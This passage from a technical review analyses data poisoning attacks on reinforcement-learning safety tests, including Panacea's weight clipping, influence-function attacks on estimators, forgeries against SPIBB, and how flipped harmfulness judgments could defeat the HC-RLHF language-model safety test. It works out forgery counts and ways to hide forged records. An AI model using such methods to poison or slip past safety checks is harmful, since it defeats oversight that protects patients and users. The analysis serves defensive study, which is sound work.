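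Ozisik and Thomas tested Panacea on the two pairs of policies described earlier, recomputing the cap for each k and adding up to 150 forgeries. The table shows how many forgeries were needed to raise the bad candidate's average lower bound above J(πb). The calculated figures come from the lower-bound formula with c in place of i*, assuming that clipping leaves the genuine records unchanged (own calculations).

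| α | Cap at k = 49 | Diabetes, reported | Diabetes, calculated | Grid-world, reported | Grid-world, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | never | never | never | never |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 59 | 58 | 68 | 61 |
| 1 | 31.1 | 53 | 53 | 55 | 54 |
| 5 | 155.6 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

Without Panacea, the attacker needed 49 forgeries in both domains, so the three larger values of α raised that number by between 0 and 19. Whatever the cap c, it still takes 49 forgeries to outweigh the safety margin, because c cancels just as i* did. The amount by which the forgeries outweigh the margin must then cover the gap between the bad candidate and the policy in use, which is 0.073 in the diabetes simulation and 0.069 in the grid-world. With a high cap, the same 49 forgeries are enough to cover this gap, but a lower cap requires more. With α = 0.1, the forgeries together always add less than 0.1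 to the estimate, and the margin offsets enough of this to keep the bound below the threshold for any number of forgeries k.

The largest mismatch in the table, 61 against a reported 68, shows how much clipping reduced the estimate from the genuine records. The reported figure fits if clipping lowered the candidate's estimate from 0.728 to about 0.69 (own calculation).

### What the IS guarantee covers

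α-security applies to a test whose threshold is J(πb) + α, but Ozisik and Thomas compared the lower bound with J(πb) alone. Their experiments therefore did not test the guarantee, and the failures at α = 0.5 and above don't contradict the theorem.

A user who leaves the threshold at J(πb) still gets a weaker guarantee. If the candidate's expected return is below J(πb) − α, the test approves it with probability less than δ, whichever k trajectories the attacker adds. With α = 0.1, this guarantee covers neither bad candidate in the experiments, since both are less than 0.1 worse than the policy in use. The test rejected them because the Chernoff-Hoeffding margin was wide enough to offset the attack's effect, which the theorem does not guarantee.

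The guarantee becomes meaningless well before α reaches 1. With the raised threshold, this happens once J(πb) + α exceeds 1. In the grid-world, where J(πb) is 0.797, that means any α above 0.203. With the original threshold, it happens once α reaches J(πb), because no policy can have a negative expected return. In the diabetes simulation, that is at α = 0.218. So in each domain, only the α = 0.1 row of the table gives a meaningful guarantee under both readings.

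The guarantee also depends on k, the number of forgeries the user expects. It still holds if the real number is lower, and the protection weakens gradually if the real number is higher. For example, if a user chooses α = 0.1 and expects 49 forgeries but faces 98, the attacker can raise the lower bound by up to 0.19 (own calculation). Without clipping, the possible rise is much larger and is proportional to i*.

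### Why the repair does not work for weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights, so clipping changes the denominator too. The estimate can then go up as well as down. In the insulin example, larger-dose days have a weight of 5 and smaller-dose days a weight of 0.556. The bad candidate is worth 0.3, the good one 0.6 and the policy in use 0.4. This is what happens to the two estimates as the cap falls (own calculation):

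| Cap | IS, bad candidate | IS, good candidate | WIS, bad candidate | WIS, good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.556 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both estimates fall under IS and move towards 0.4 under WIS. Once the cap reaches the smallest weight, every record has the same weight, so WIS equals the average return in the log. That average estimates J(πb) and does not depend on the candidate.

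Panacea's cap for WIS is

c = i_min · (α − d) / ( k · (1 − α + d) )

This cap is below i_min, the smallest possible weight, whenever α is less than k/(k + 1) + d, which is about 0.5 for one forgery and 0.98 for 49. For any sensible α, Panacea therefore makes all the weights equal. In the insulin example, k = 15 and α = 0.1 give a cap of 0.0041, while every day has a weight of at least 0.556 (own calculations). The cap is so low because it has to keep k forgeries from dominating the genuine records even if those records have a combined weight of only i_min.

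The published results look like those of a test that ignores the candidate. In the diabetes simulation, WIS with Panacea broke at 65 forgeries for α = 0.01 and also at 65 for α = 0.5, though one α is fifty times the other. In the grid-world it never broke. If the estimate is just an average of n genuine returns and k perfect ones, the lower bound reaches J(πb) once

k/(n + k) · (1 − J(πb)) > √( ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k)) )

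This condition doesn't depend on the candidate's value. It predicts a break at k = 62 in the diabetes simulation, where J(πb) = 0.218, and at k = 253 in the grid-world, where J(πb) = 0.797. The grid-world figure is far beyond the 150 that Ozisik and Thomas tried. An error of 0.0015 in the diabetes J(πb), which they estimated from 10,000 runs, would explain the difference between 62 and 65 (own calculations).

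The results at α = 1 also fit. For a single forgery, the formula then caps the weights at about 95,000 times i_min. In the diabetes simulation this cap was evidently too high to help, because one forgery broke the test, just as it does without Panacea. In the grid-world the test never broke. The weights there span many more orders of magnitude, so even this cap can clip most of them.

With Panacea, the WIS test on a clean log compares an estimate of J(πb), minus a margin, with J(πb) itself. It therefore rejects every candidate, good or bad, at least 95% of the time. This respects the limit δ, but so would a test that always rejected, so the rise from 1 forgery to 65 is not a useful gain in robustness.

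For small α, the formal guarantee fails too. The published proof relies on the genuine records having a combined weight of at least i_min. This is true before clipping, but once the weights are capped at c, n records have a combined weight of at most n·c, which can be much smaller. When all weights are equal, k perfect forgeries can raise the lower bound by up to k/(n + k) + d, however low the cap is. With 1,500 genuine records, 15 forgeries are enough for this increase to exceed 0.01. Suppose a user in the diabetes simulation chooses α = 0.01, correctly supplies k = 150, and raises the threshold to 0.228 as the definition requires. The poisoned log has an average return of about 0.289 and a lower bound of about 0.259, so the bad candidate passes (own calculations). The proof for IS does not have this problem.

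### How many good policies does the IS version reject?

A safety test requires extra data even when nobody attacks it. Thomas and colleagues suggested measuring how much by comparing when an ordinary algorithm starts to behave safely with when the safe algorithm starts to return new policies often. On their simulated diabetes patient, the safe algorithm reached that point after roughly 100 to 150 days. That experiment used the more lenient t-test and a rough model of the patient to reduce the variance of its estimates, so the figures below, which use the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, are much larger.

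A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper doubted that Panacea would be useful in practice, because the cap on the importance weights has to fall as k rises. Panacea's usefulness depends on how extreme the weights are and on whether k grows with the size of the log.

In the insulin example with one choice a day, clipping doesn't help. The good candidate needs about 940 days of clean data to pass the ordinary test. Raising the threshold to protect against fifteen forgeries, without clipping the weights, increases this to about 1,600 days. A lower cap would narrow the margin and allow a smaller α, but it would lower the estimate by more than that, because so much of the candidate's value comes from the larger-dose days.

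Clipping helps a great deal when there are three choices a day. Suppose the candidate still picks the larger dose half the time and the day's return is the average over the three doses, so the policies are again worth 0.6 and 0.4. The largest weight is now 125. Without a cap, the candidate would need about 585,000 days to pass even on clean data. With a cap of 13.9, it would pass after about 26,000 days on clean data, or about 30,000 with protection against fifteen forgeries. The α in that case is only 0.007 (own calculations).

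But this calculation fixes the number of forgeries at fifteen, so their share of the log shrinks as the log grows. If the attacker can always fabricate 1% of the log, the cap of 13.9 requires an α of about 0.14. The candidate's clipped value is 0.51, so its lower bound can never reach the raised threshold of 0.54, however much data the user collects. No other cap does better (own calculation). With Panacea, collecting more data can therefore offset a fixed number of forgeries but not a 1% contamination rate, even for a candidate that is 50% better than the policy in use.

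### Choosing k and α

The same reviewer pointed out that a realistic limit on k could vary widely between fields. Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing the limit on the known error rates of data-processing systems, for example in natural language processing or computer vision.

Panacea requires an upper limit on the number of bad records, but an error rate gives only the expected number. At a rate of 1%, a log of 1,500 trajectories has 15 bad ones on average. If the errors are independent, a user who wants to be 99% sure of not underestimating them would need to enter about 25. The remaining 1% chance of an underestimate adds to the test's own error limit. If the 1% rate applies to individual entries instead, and each trajectory has 20 entries, about 18% of trajectories contain an error. With α = 0.1, the cap is then 0.54 (own calculations). The average of the capped values can't exceed 0.54,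 so no candidate could replace a policy worth more than that.

A deliberate attacker has no error rate from which to estimate k, so for an insulin pump, a limit on k would have to come from how the data are collected, such as how many days of records someone could upload before anyone noticed.

Ozisik and Thomas advise choosing α based on how much good and bad policies differ in the user's field, and they admit that the choice may be difficult. Their experiments show that the usable range of α is narrow. The policies in the diabetes simulation differ by 0.073, so a user who cares about differences of that size needs an α below 0.073. But a very small α makes approval impossible. For k = 49, an α of 0.02 gives a cap of 0.62, so no candidate could reach the grid-world's threshold of 0.797.

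With k = 49 and α = 0.1, the margin on a clean log is 0.098. If the user also raises the threshold by 0.1, a candidate has to beat the policy in use by almost 0.2 after clipping. In the grid-world, the candidate would need a clipped value of about 0.995, which almost no policy can reach. The margin and the threshold increase are both proportional to α, so a larger α makes approval harder unless the higher cap raises the estimate by more than the two requirements grow (own calculations).

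### Does it help the attacker to know about the cap?

Another reviewer asked what happens if the attacker knows that Panacea is in use. Ozisik and Thomas answer that the best attack stays the same, because increasing a forged record's weight or return still never reduces the lower bound. Their analysis already assumes this attack, and the IS guarantee holds even if the attacker knows c exactly.

An attacker who knows the cap, however, can hide the attack more easily. With clipping, any forgery with a weight of at least c does as much damage as one with a weight of i*. If the cap is 3.1, the attacker can copy the actions of a genuine day that the candidate is moderately more likely to produce than the behavior policy, instead of using strange trajectories that repeat one state and action. An analyst who inspects the records with the largest weights would then no longer find the forgeries at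 the top of the list.

Under WIS with equal weights, only the forged record's return matters, not its actions. A glucose sensor stuck at the target value is then as harmful as a deliberate attack. In the diabetes simulation, about 65 days of such readings would be enough to get any candidate approved, whatever doses the patient took.

### Follow-up work

There has been very little follow-up work on Panacea. *Concentration Inequalities in the Wild*, Ozisik's 2021 doctoral dissertation, repeats the 2020 analysis with the same formulas, break points and WIS proof, including the step that fails for small α. Ozisik's later *Research Statement* lists average-case analysis, tools from robust statistics and adding random noise to the data as directions for future work, but reports no new results on Panacea.

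Other researchers have mostly worked on related problems. Lobo and colleagues attacked five off-policy evaluation methods and concluded in 2024 that the field still needed methods that are statistically robust to poisoning. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) studies how to estimate a policy's value when an adversary can arbitrarily change a small fraction of the rewards, but nothing else. The data come from one continuous run, so each record depends on the one before, a difficulty that Panacea avoids. But the records contain only states and rewards. Without actions, there are no importance weights to forge, so the method can't replace Panacea in a safety test.

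## Do other evaluation methods and safety tests share the weakness?

Ozisik and Thomas attacked one kind of safety test, using whole invented trajectories. There are many other ways to estimate a policy's value from old data, some algorithms are designed to guarantee a safe improvement without a separate test, and a version of the test now exists for language models. Researchers have poisoned the data of several other estimators and found that each can give badly wrong estimates on at least one problem. There appears to be no published poisoning experiment on the algorithms without a separate test or on the language-model version, so claims about their vulnerability to poisoning rest on inference.

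### Small changes to real records

Lobo and colleagues kept every trajectory in the log and altered some of the recorded states. They published a workshop version, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Algorithms* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2022), and then presented the full paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence the same year. Their preprint dates from 2024.

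They attacked five estimators:

- Weighted importance sampling (WIS) is the same estimator as in the 2020 study.
- Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) weights each reward separately, using only the actions up to that point, and doesn't divide by the sum of the weights as WIS does.
- Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling (CPDIS) also weights each reward separately, but at every step it divides by the sum of the weights.
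- Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) uses no weights. It fits a function that predicts the future return from each state and action, so that each prediction roughly equals the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the state that follows.
- The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) starts from predictions like BRM's and uses importance weights to correct their errors.

The data came from five simulations: chemotherapy for cancer, drug treatment for HIV, Mountain Car, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and a gridworld with continuous coordinates. In each, the candidate was a trained policy that always takes the same action in a given state. The policy in use was the candidate with random actions mixed in at a rate of 10% for HIV and 5% elsewhere.

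The attacker knows the log, the candidate and the estimation procedure. In the experiments, the attacker could change only states, not actions or rewards, and could move each chosen state only a limited distance. But the analyst had to estimate the old policy's action probabilities from the log, and false states can distort those estimates and therefore the weights. This attack isn't possible in the 2020 study, where the analyst knows πb exactly.

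### How influence functions find the records that matter

Finding the most damaging changes by brute force is impractical even for a small log. An attacker would have to refit the estimator for every possible set of records and measure how far the result moved, and there are far too many sets.

An influence function replaces the search with a derivative. For each record, it approximates how fast the final estimate V would change if that record changed slightly. The score has two parts, because a record xᵢ enters the estimate directly and also affects the fitted parameters θ, such as the estimated action probabilities:

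Iᵢ = ∂V/∂xᵢ + (∂V/∂θ) · (∂θ/∂xᵢ)

The last factor describes how the fit would shift if the analyst repeated it with the altered record. It can be approximated from the curvature of the fitting objective, without refitting anything. If the changes δᵢ are small, the total effect is roughly the sum of the separate effects:

change in V ≈ Σ Iᵢ · δᵢ

The attacker ranks the records by the size of their scores, takes as many from the top as the budget allows, and moves each one as far as permitted in the direction its score indicates. A final step scales the changes back if the approximation has overshot. Because the method is approximate, an ideal attacker could cause errors at least as large as the ones it produces.

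### What the attack achieved

Lobo and colleagues report that corrupting 3% to 5% of the states produced errors of more than 340% in the HIV simulation and 100% in Mountain Car. The table shows each estimator's percentage error when the attacker could move a state by up to half the typical distance between two states in the data. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Simulation | WIS | CPDIS | PDIS | BRM | WDR |
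|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.7 | 0.5–0.6 | 9–11 | 0.9–1.0 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 1.4–2.4 | 343–441 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 0 | 0 | 97–98 | 95–98 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole | 0.02–0.05 | 0 | 4.5–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 47–99 | 98–100 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.02–0.03 |

The caption to these figures gives the corrupted fraction as 1.0, which by the paper's definition would mean that every state was corrupted. That may be a misprint, since a separate HIV experiment with 5% of states corrupted gave similar errors of 334% for BRM and 118% for WDR.

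Every estimator is safe on some of the five problems and fragile on others. BRM and WDR are by far the worst on HIV, but their estimates hardly change on Mountain Car, where the three estimators that rely on weights alone fail. The PDIS result on Cartpole shows how large unnormalised weights can become. The analyst had set a floor of 0.01 on each estimated action probability, but that still allows a ratio of up to 100 at each step, and the ratios are multiplied together. Panacea avoids this by capping the weight of the whole trajectory.

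Only an upward error can get a bad policy approved, so the largest errors aren't necessarily the most dangerous. According to the listed settings, the attacks on the HIV and gridworld simulations lowered the estimate, while those on Cancer and Mountain Car raised it.

Purely random changes did little damage. But in the cancer and HIV simulations, an attacker who picked records at random and then moved each in its most harmful direction did almost as much damage as the full attack. Lobo and colleagues suggest that all the records in those simulations had similar influence. If so, an analyst would gain very little by guarding only the few most influential ones.

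Standard anomaly detectors didn't solve the problem either. In an attack on WDR that altered 5% of the cancer records, one detector flagged every altered record but also 26% of the unaltered ones, so about five out of six flagged records were unaltered (own calculation). Another detector flagged only 2% of the altered records.

### Why WIS looks resilient in one study and fragile in the other

WIS was among the most resilient estimators in this study, yet a single trajectory defeated it in the 2020 experiments. The results don't conflict, because the attacks, weights and measures of success all differed.

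An attacker who invents a trajectory can give it a perfect return. An attacker who can change only states is limited to the returns already in the log, and WIS cannot exceed the highest of them because it is a weighted average of those returns. In the insulin example with the bad candidate, making WIS ignore every larger-dose day would raise the estimate from 0.3 to 0.425, the average on smaller-dose days, and the lower bound to 0.393, just short of the threshold of 0.4 (own calculation). An attacker who could put all the weight on the patient's highest-return days would succeed, but that takes much finer control.

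The policies in the 2022 study were also nearly identical, which keeps the weights small. In the cancer simulation, a genuine trajectory that follows the candidate at all 30 steps has a weight of about 2.1, and around 234 of the 500 trajectories do so. Each therefore contributes less than half a percent of the WIS estimate (own calculations, using the true action probabilities). Lobo and colleagues suggest that dividing by the sum of the weights limits any one record's importance. This holds when the weights are similar, but not when one is much larger than the rest, as in the 2020 study.

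The Mountain Car results fit this explanation. With three actions and 150 steps, a trajectory has about a 0.6% chance of following the candidate throughout, so only one or two of the 250 trajectories should carry any real weight (own calculation, assuming episodes run to full length). A small change to a state can make the candidate prefer a different action from the recorded one, which removes that trajectory's weight. An error of almost exactly 100% is consistent with the estimate collapsing to zero because no trajectory had any weight left. The paper doesn't give the cause, but WIS, PDIS and CPDIS all depend on those few trajectories, while BRM doesn't use weights.

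The two poisoning budgets aren't comparable either. Mountain Car has 37,500 states, so an attacker who can alter 5% of them could change seven steps in every trajectory. In all five simulations, 5% is enough to alter every trajectory at least once (own calculations), whereas the 2020 attacker did not change any genuine records.

An error in an estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. In the 2020 diabetes simulation, an attacker had to raise the WIS estimate by about 72% to get the bad candidate approved, while in the grid-world 14% would have been enough (own calculations). An error below 1%, as WIS had in four of the five simulations, would not have changed either decision, but it could get a candidate approved if its lower bound was already just below the threshold. Lobo and colleagues computed no lower bounds and ran no safety test, so their results show that estimates can be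 wrong but not how often a test would approve a bad policy.

### Safe improvement without a separate test

A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked about two algorithms that build safety into the search for a new policy instead of testing a finished candidate. The reviewer guessed that these algorithms "are not robust at all" and that a counterexample would be easy to construct.

Marek Petrik and colleagues published the first of these algorithms in 2016. It estimates a model of the environment from the log, with a margin of error that is wider where there are fewer records. It then searches for the policy that improves most on the old one in the worst environment within that margin. Finding this policy exactly is computationally intractable, so they proposed an approximation. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) notes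 that the approximation still needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee, and reports that this test always failed in its experiments.

Laroche and colleagues' own algorithm, SPIBB, published in final form in 2019, is simpler. It counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, N∧, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. Among the remaining actions, it chooses whichever looks best in the estimated model. They tested SPIBB on 100,000 randomly generated data sets per setting and measured average performance over the worst 1% of runs, but all the records were genuine.

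Forged records can also make SPIBB choose a worse policy. For the insulin patient harmed by the larger dose, the log has 150 larger-dose days with an average return of 0.175 and 1,350 smaller-dose days with an average return of 0.425. Both doses meet SPIBB's record threshold of N∧ = 50, so it correctly chooses the smaller dose every day. If an attacker adds 66 larger-dose days with a perfect return, the larger dose's average rises to 0.427 and SPIBB switches to it completely. The new policy is worth 0.175, less than half the value of the old one. On the same log, the attacker needed 86 forged records to defeat the IS test and 70 to defeat the WIS test, and the policy those tests approved was worth 0.3 (own calculations).

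Copying the old policy offers little protection against deliberate forgery, because the attacker can supply the missing records. Suppose the old policy allows a third dose that does not appear in the log. With N∧ = 5, five forged days with a perfect return would make that dose the only one SPIBB chooses (own calculation).

A much higher threshold would make this harder. The original theory gives a value of N∧ at which the guarantee holds for every action:

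N∧ = 8·V² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ )

Here V is the largest possible return, ζ is the shortfall that the user will tolerate, γ is the discount factor, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Even for a single state, two doses, one decision and a tolerance of 0.1, this requires about 4,060 records of each dose. The patient takes the larger dose on a tenth of days, so collecting enough records of it would take roughly 40,600 days (own calculation). With only 1,500 days, SPIBB would keep the old policy, whether that policy was good or bad.

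Users therefore tend to pick a lower N∧ by hand, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms. SPIBB then still has a formal guarantee, but the tolerance can be too large to be useful. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found that useful bounds need huge amounts of data even for the provably safe variants. They also showed that Soft-SPIBB, a popular variant, lacked the guarantee its inventors had claimed.

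These algorithms can also fail without an attacker when an assumption is wrong. In *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023), SPIBB sometimes produced a policy worse than the old one in simulations where the agent couldn't see the full state. Giving the agent more memory fixed this, but raising N∧ from 5 to 50 wasn't enough.

None of these papers poisoned any data. The insulin calculation shows that SPIBB can be fooled in principle, but not how many forgeries it would take in a realistic problem with many states. The claim that Petrik and colleagues' algorithm shares the weakness is purely an inference. Its guarantee holds only if the true environment lies within the margin of error, and forged records can shift that margin away from the true environment while narrowing it. Ozisik and Thomas left such methods out of their analysis, though they noted that α-security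 could be applied to them.

### A safety test for language models

HC-RLHF, a method by Chittepu and colleagues, adapts the Seldonian test to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models. The prompt is the state, and the model's whole response is the action. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns from their choices to score each response.

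HC-RLHF learns two such scores. The reward model learns from judgments about which response is more helpful, and the cost model from judgments about which is more harmful. Both use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that people judge response A more harmful than response B depends only on the difference between their costs:

Pr(A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

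Training then maximises the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit τ. Afterwards, the candidate answers m prompts held back for the test, and the cost model scores the responses. The test calculates an upper bound on the expected cost,

average cost + t · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t is a value from Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for large m and δ = 0.1. The algorithm returns the candidate only if this bound is within the limit.

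The test needs no importance weights because the candidate can write its own responses instead of relying on an old model's. Each test prompt therefore counts equally, which removes the weakness that the single-trajectory attack exploits.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest, each time with 1,000 resampled training examples and δ = 0.1, which allows a failure rate of 10%. None of the 30 resulting models exceeded the cost limit. If the runs were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the 10% guarantee (own calculation). But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment did not show the test rejecting a harmful one.

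Another experiment, run only once, used 72,000 training examples, reserved 4,000 for the test and tried five cost limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a guarantee, missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with the rest tied.

The guarantee covers the expected score from the cost model, not harm itself. It also relies on the t-test's assumption of normality and on users sending the same kinds of prompts as in the test. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would leave the fit to the human judgments unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF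 leaves these terms out, so the human judgments don't determine what a cost of zero means (own inference from the formula).

### Where poisoned preferences could enter

An attacker could tamper with the test prompts, for example by adding harmless ones that lower the average cost. Suppose a candidate has an average cost of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 5 on 4,000 prompts, and the limit is 0. If its response to each added prompt has a cost of −10, the attacker needs 246 prompts to make the candidate pass, or nearly 6% of the enlarged set (own calculation with invented figures).

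Poisoned helpfulness judgments could cause the reward model to score harmful responses higher. This would make the candidate worse, but an accurate cost model could still detect the harm.

The harmfulness judgments are a more serious weak point, because the cost model learns from them and the test relies on the cost model. Suppose people judge one type of dangerous response more harmful than a safe response 95% of the time, which corresponds to a cost difference of 2.9. If an attacker reverses 45% of those comparisons, the split becomes 50–50 and the difference disappears. If this type makes up 1% of the data, the attacker needs to reverse only 0.45% of all judgments (own calculation, assuming the cost model learns about this type only from these comparisons). More test prompts wouldn't help, because the cost model would give the dangerous responses the same low score every time. The check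 on the 30 trained models wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it used the same cost model. An outside judge such as GPT-4 might reveal it.

Chittepu and colleagues did not test any of these attacks. The closest evidence comes from 2026 experiments on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on human comparisons, without a reward or cost model.

The results vary widely. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) reversed 7 of 50 real comparisons and moved a simple policy almost exactly to the attacker's target. The poisoned policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean data. They chose a target that seven reversals could reach, so seven may not be enough for other targets. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 2% of the preference data was enough for a high success rate against models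 that process images and text, and it left their general abilities largely intact.

By contrast, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned, the attack's success rate on new prompts was only 30% for one model and 7% for another. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's response in more than 98% of the poisoned training examples. Teaching a model a false preference therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it to new prompts.

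These experiments show that poisoned comparisons can change a model trained with DPO. They could plausibly change HC-RLHF's cost model too, because both methods learn from comparisons through the same formula. Yang and colleagues also show mathematically that reversing a comparison has a similar effect on a simple linear reward model. But HC-RLHF's cost model is a large neural network, and nobody appears to have shown that poisoning it gets a harmful language model past the test more often than δ allows.

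*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a defence for DPO that removes or downweights the comparisons whose reversal could do the most damage. For simple policies, and as long as training stays within a bounded region, the method limits how far any K reversals can move the trained policy from the one clean data would have produced. Like Panacea, it needs the user to supply an upper limit on K. Because it limits changes to the trained policy, it would need a counterpart for cost models before it could protect HC-RLHF's test.

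## What do certified defences for offline reinforcement learning guarantee?

Two published methods for offline reinforcement learning certify a limit on how much a given number of poisoned training records can change the learned policy, whatever those records contain. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits the log into parts, trains a policy on each part and chooses every action by a vote among the policies. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence.

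Both methods let a user compute numerical guarantees for a particular log. Most theory on corrupted logs, including *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026), instead gives general bounds on how far the learned policy is from the best possible one. But neither certificate shows that the learned policy is at least as good as the policy in use, which is what a safety test has to establish.

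### Splitting the log and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, devised the vote for image classifiers. Wu and colleagues adapted it to policies in three steps.

1. Assign every trajectory to one of u groups, using a rule that depends only on the trajectory itself. For video games, they add up all the pixel values in the trajectory, divide by u and use the remainder as the group number.
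2. Train one policy on each group, with any offline reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. In each state, let every policy choose an action, and take the action with the most votes. A fixed rule breaks ties.

Adding or removing a trajectory changes only one group, so it can change only one policy and one vote. This would not hold if the groups were filled in order of arrival, because one extra trajectory at the start would shift all the later ones. Training also has to be repeatable, or a policy's vote could change even though its data had not. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records and fix the random seed.

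Suppose 50 policies vote on an insulin dose, with 30 votes for a small dose, 15 for a medium one and 5 for a large one. At worst, a corrupted trajectory moves one vote from small to medium, which cuts the lead of 15 by two. After seven such changes the small dose still wins by 23 to 22. After eight it loses by 22 to 23. A lead of more than 2K votes therefore fixes the action against any K additions or removals. The largest K that the vote can withstand is

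K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the tie-break favours the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues prove that no better general formula exists, because for some learning algorithms one more trajectory is enough to change the action.

K can never exceed u/2, however long the log is. Using more groups raises this limit but leaves less data for each policy. If the 1,500-day insulin log were split into 50 groups, each policy would get 30 days of data, only about three of them with the larger dose. About two of the groups would have no larger-dose days (own calculation).

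Wu and colleagues tested the method on two video games, Freeway (crossing a busy road) and Breakout (a bat-and-ball game), and on a highway driving simulator. They used 50 groups and several learning algorithms, including DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the value of each action. With DQN, the average K per step was 16.8 in Freeway, 7.2 in the driving simulator and 2.1 in Breakout. Voting had little effect on reward in Freeway (11.0, compared with 12.0 for a single policy trained on the whole log) or in the driving simulator (29.1, compared with 28.9). In Breakout, the average reward fell from 98 to 60, although scores varied widely from run to run.

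### Pooling votes over time

A policy can be stable in most states and still fail at one critical moment, such as when the ball is about to reach the bat. Wu and colleagues try to protect such moments by adding up the votes from the last few states.

In their example, six policies choose between two actions. They split three to three in the current state, so a single corrupted trajectory could change the result. When votes are pooled over the last seven states, however, the first action leads by 36 to 6. Changing a policy that voted for the first action all seven times cuts this 30-vote lead by 14. The pooled vote therefore withstands two corrupted trajectories but not three.

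Another version chooses the number of states at each step to get the largest average lead. In the same example, it withstands only one corrupted trajectory, because the attacker can also influence the number of states chosen.

Pooling assumes that the right action changes slowly. This is roughly true in Freeway, where the player mostly moves forward, and pooling four states raised the average K from 16.8 to 17.2. In Breakout, pooling cut the reward from 60 to 15 without raising K, and in the driving simulator it cut the reward from 29.1 to 13.4. Insulin doses have to respond to the latest glucose reading and the next meal, so pooling votes from earlier meals would probably do harm too.

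### From single actions to total reward

If the attacker's budget exceeds K in even one state, the policy may take a different action there and reach states it would not otherwise have visited. Wu and colleagues therefore bound the total reward by searching all the trajectories that could result.

The search starts from a fixed first state and works out which actions could win the vote. With K corrupted trajectories, an attacker can give an action a up to K extra votes, but has to take them from its rivals. The action can win if

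Σ max(n_b − n_a − K + t_b, 0) ≤ K

where the sum runs over the rival actions b, and t_b is 1 if a tie between a and b goes to b. In the insulin vote above, only the small dose can win with a budget of seven. The medium dose becomes possible at eight and the large dose at thirteen (own calculation).

Each possible action creates a branch to a new state, where the search repeats the calculation. The lowest total reward on any branch is the certified bound. The search then raises K to the next value that makes another action possible, and adds the new branches.

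This works only in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. For other environments, Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the possible next states to get a bound that holds with high probability, but they leave this for future work. The same insulin dose does not always affect a patient's glucose in the same way, so the existing bound would not cover insulin dosing.

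The number of branches can also grow exponentially, so the search covered only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout, but all 30 steps of the driving task. With the basic vote and DQN, the unpoisoned policy scored 4 points in the shortened Freeway run and 2 in Breakout, where losing one point is a 50% drop.

### Training with noise

Liu and colleagues use differential privacy, which was originally meant to protect the people whose records are in a data set. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any output by only a limited amount. That also limits the damage a fabricated record can do.

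At each training step, the algorithm picks some trajectories at random and calculates how each would change the policy's neural network. It scales down any change that exceeds a set limit, averages the changes and adds random noise. The noise level σ sets the size of the noise relative to the limit.

Write M(D) for the policy that this training produces from a log D. For any two logs D and D̃ that differ by no more than the poisoning budget, and any set S of policies,

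Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · Pr(M(D̃) ∈ S) + δ_DP

Smaller values of ε_DP and δ_DP mean stronger protection, and both values grow with the budget. If total rewards lie between 0 and b, and J is the expected reward after training on the clean log, the expected reward after training on the poisoned log is at least

e^(−ε_DP) · (J − b·δ_DP)

To prove this, let S be the set of policies whose expected reward is above t, for any score t. The privacy inequality limits how much more likely clean training is than poisoned training to produce a policy in S. Integrating the probability of S over t from 0 to b gives the expected reward, so integrating both sides of the inequality gives J ≤ e^(ε_DP) · J̃ + b·δ_DP, where J̃ is the expected reward after poisoned training. Rearranging gives the bound.

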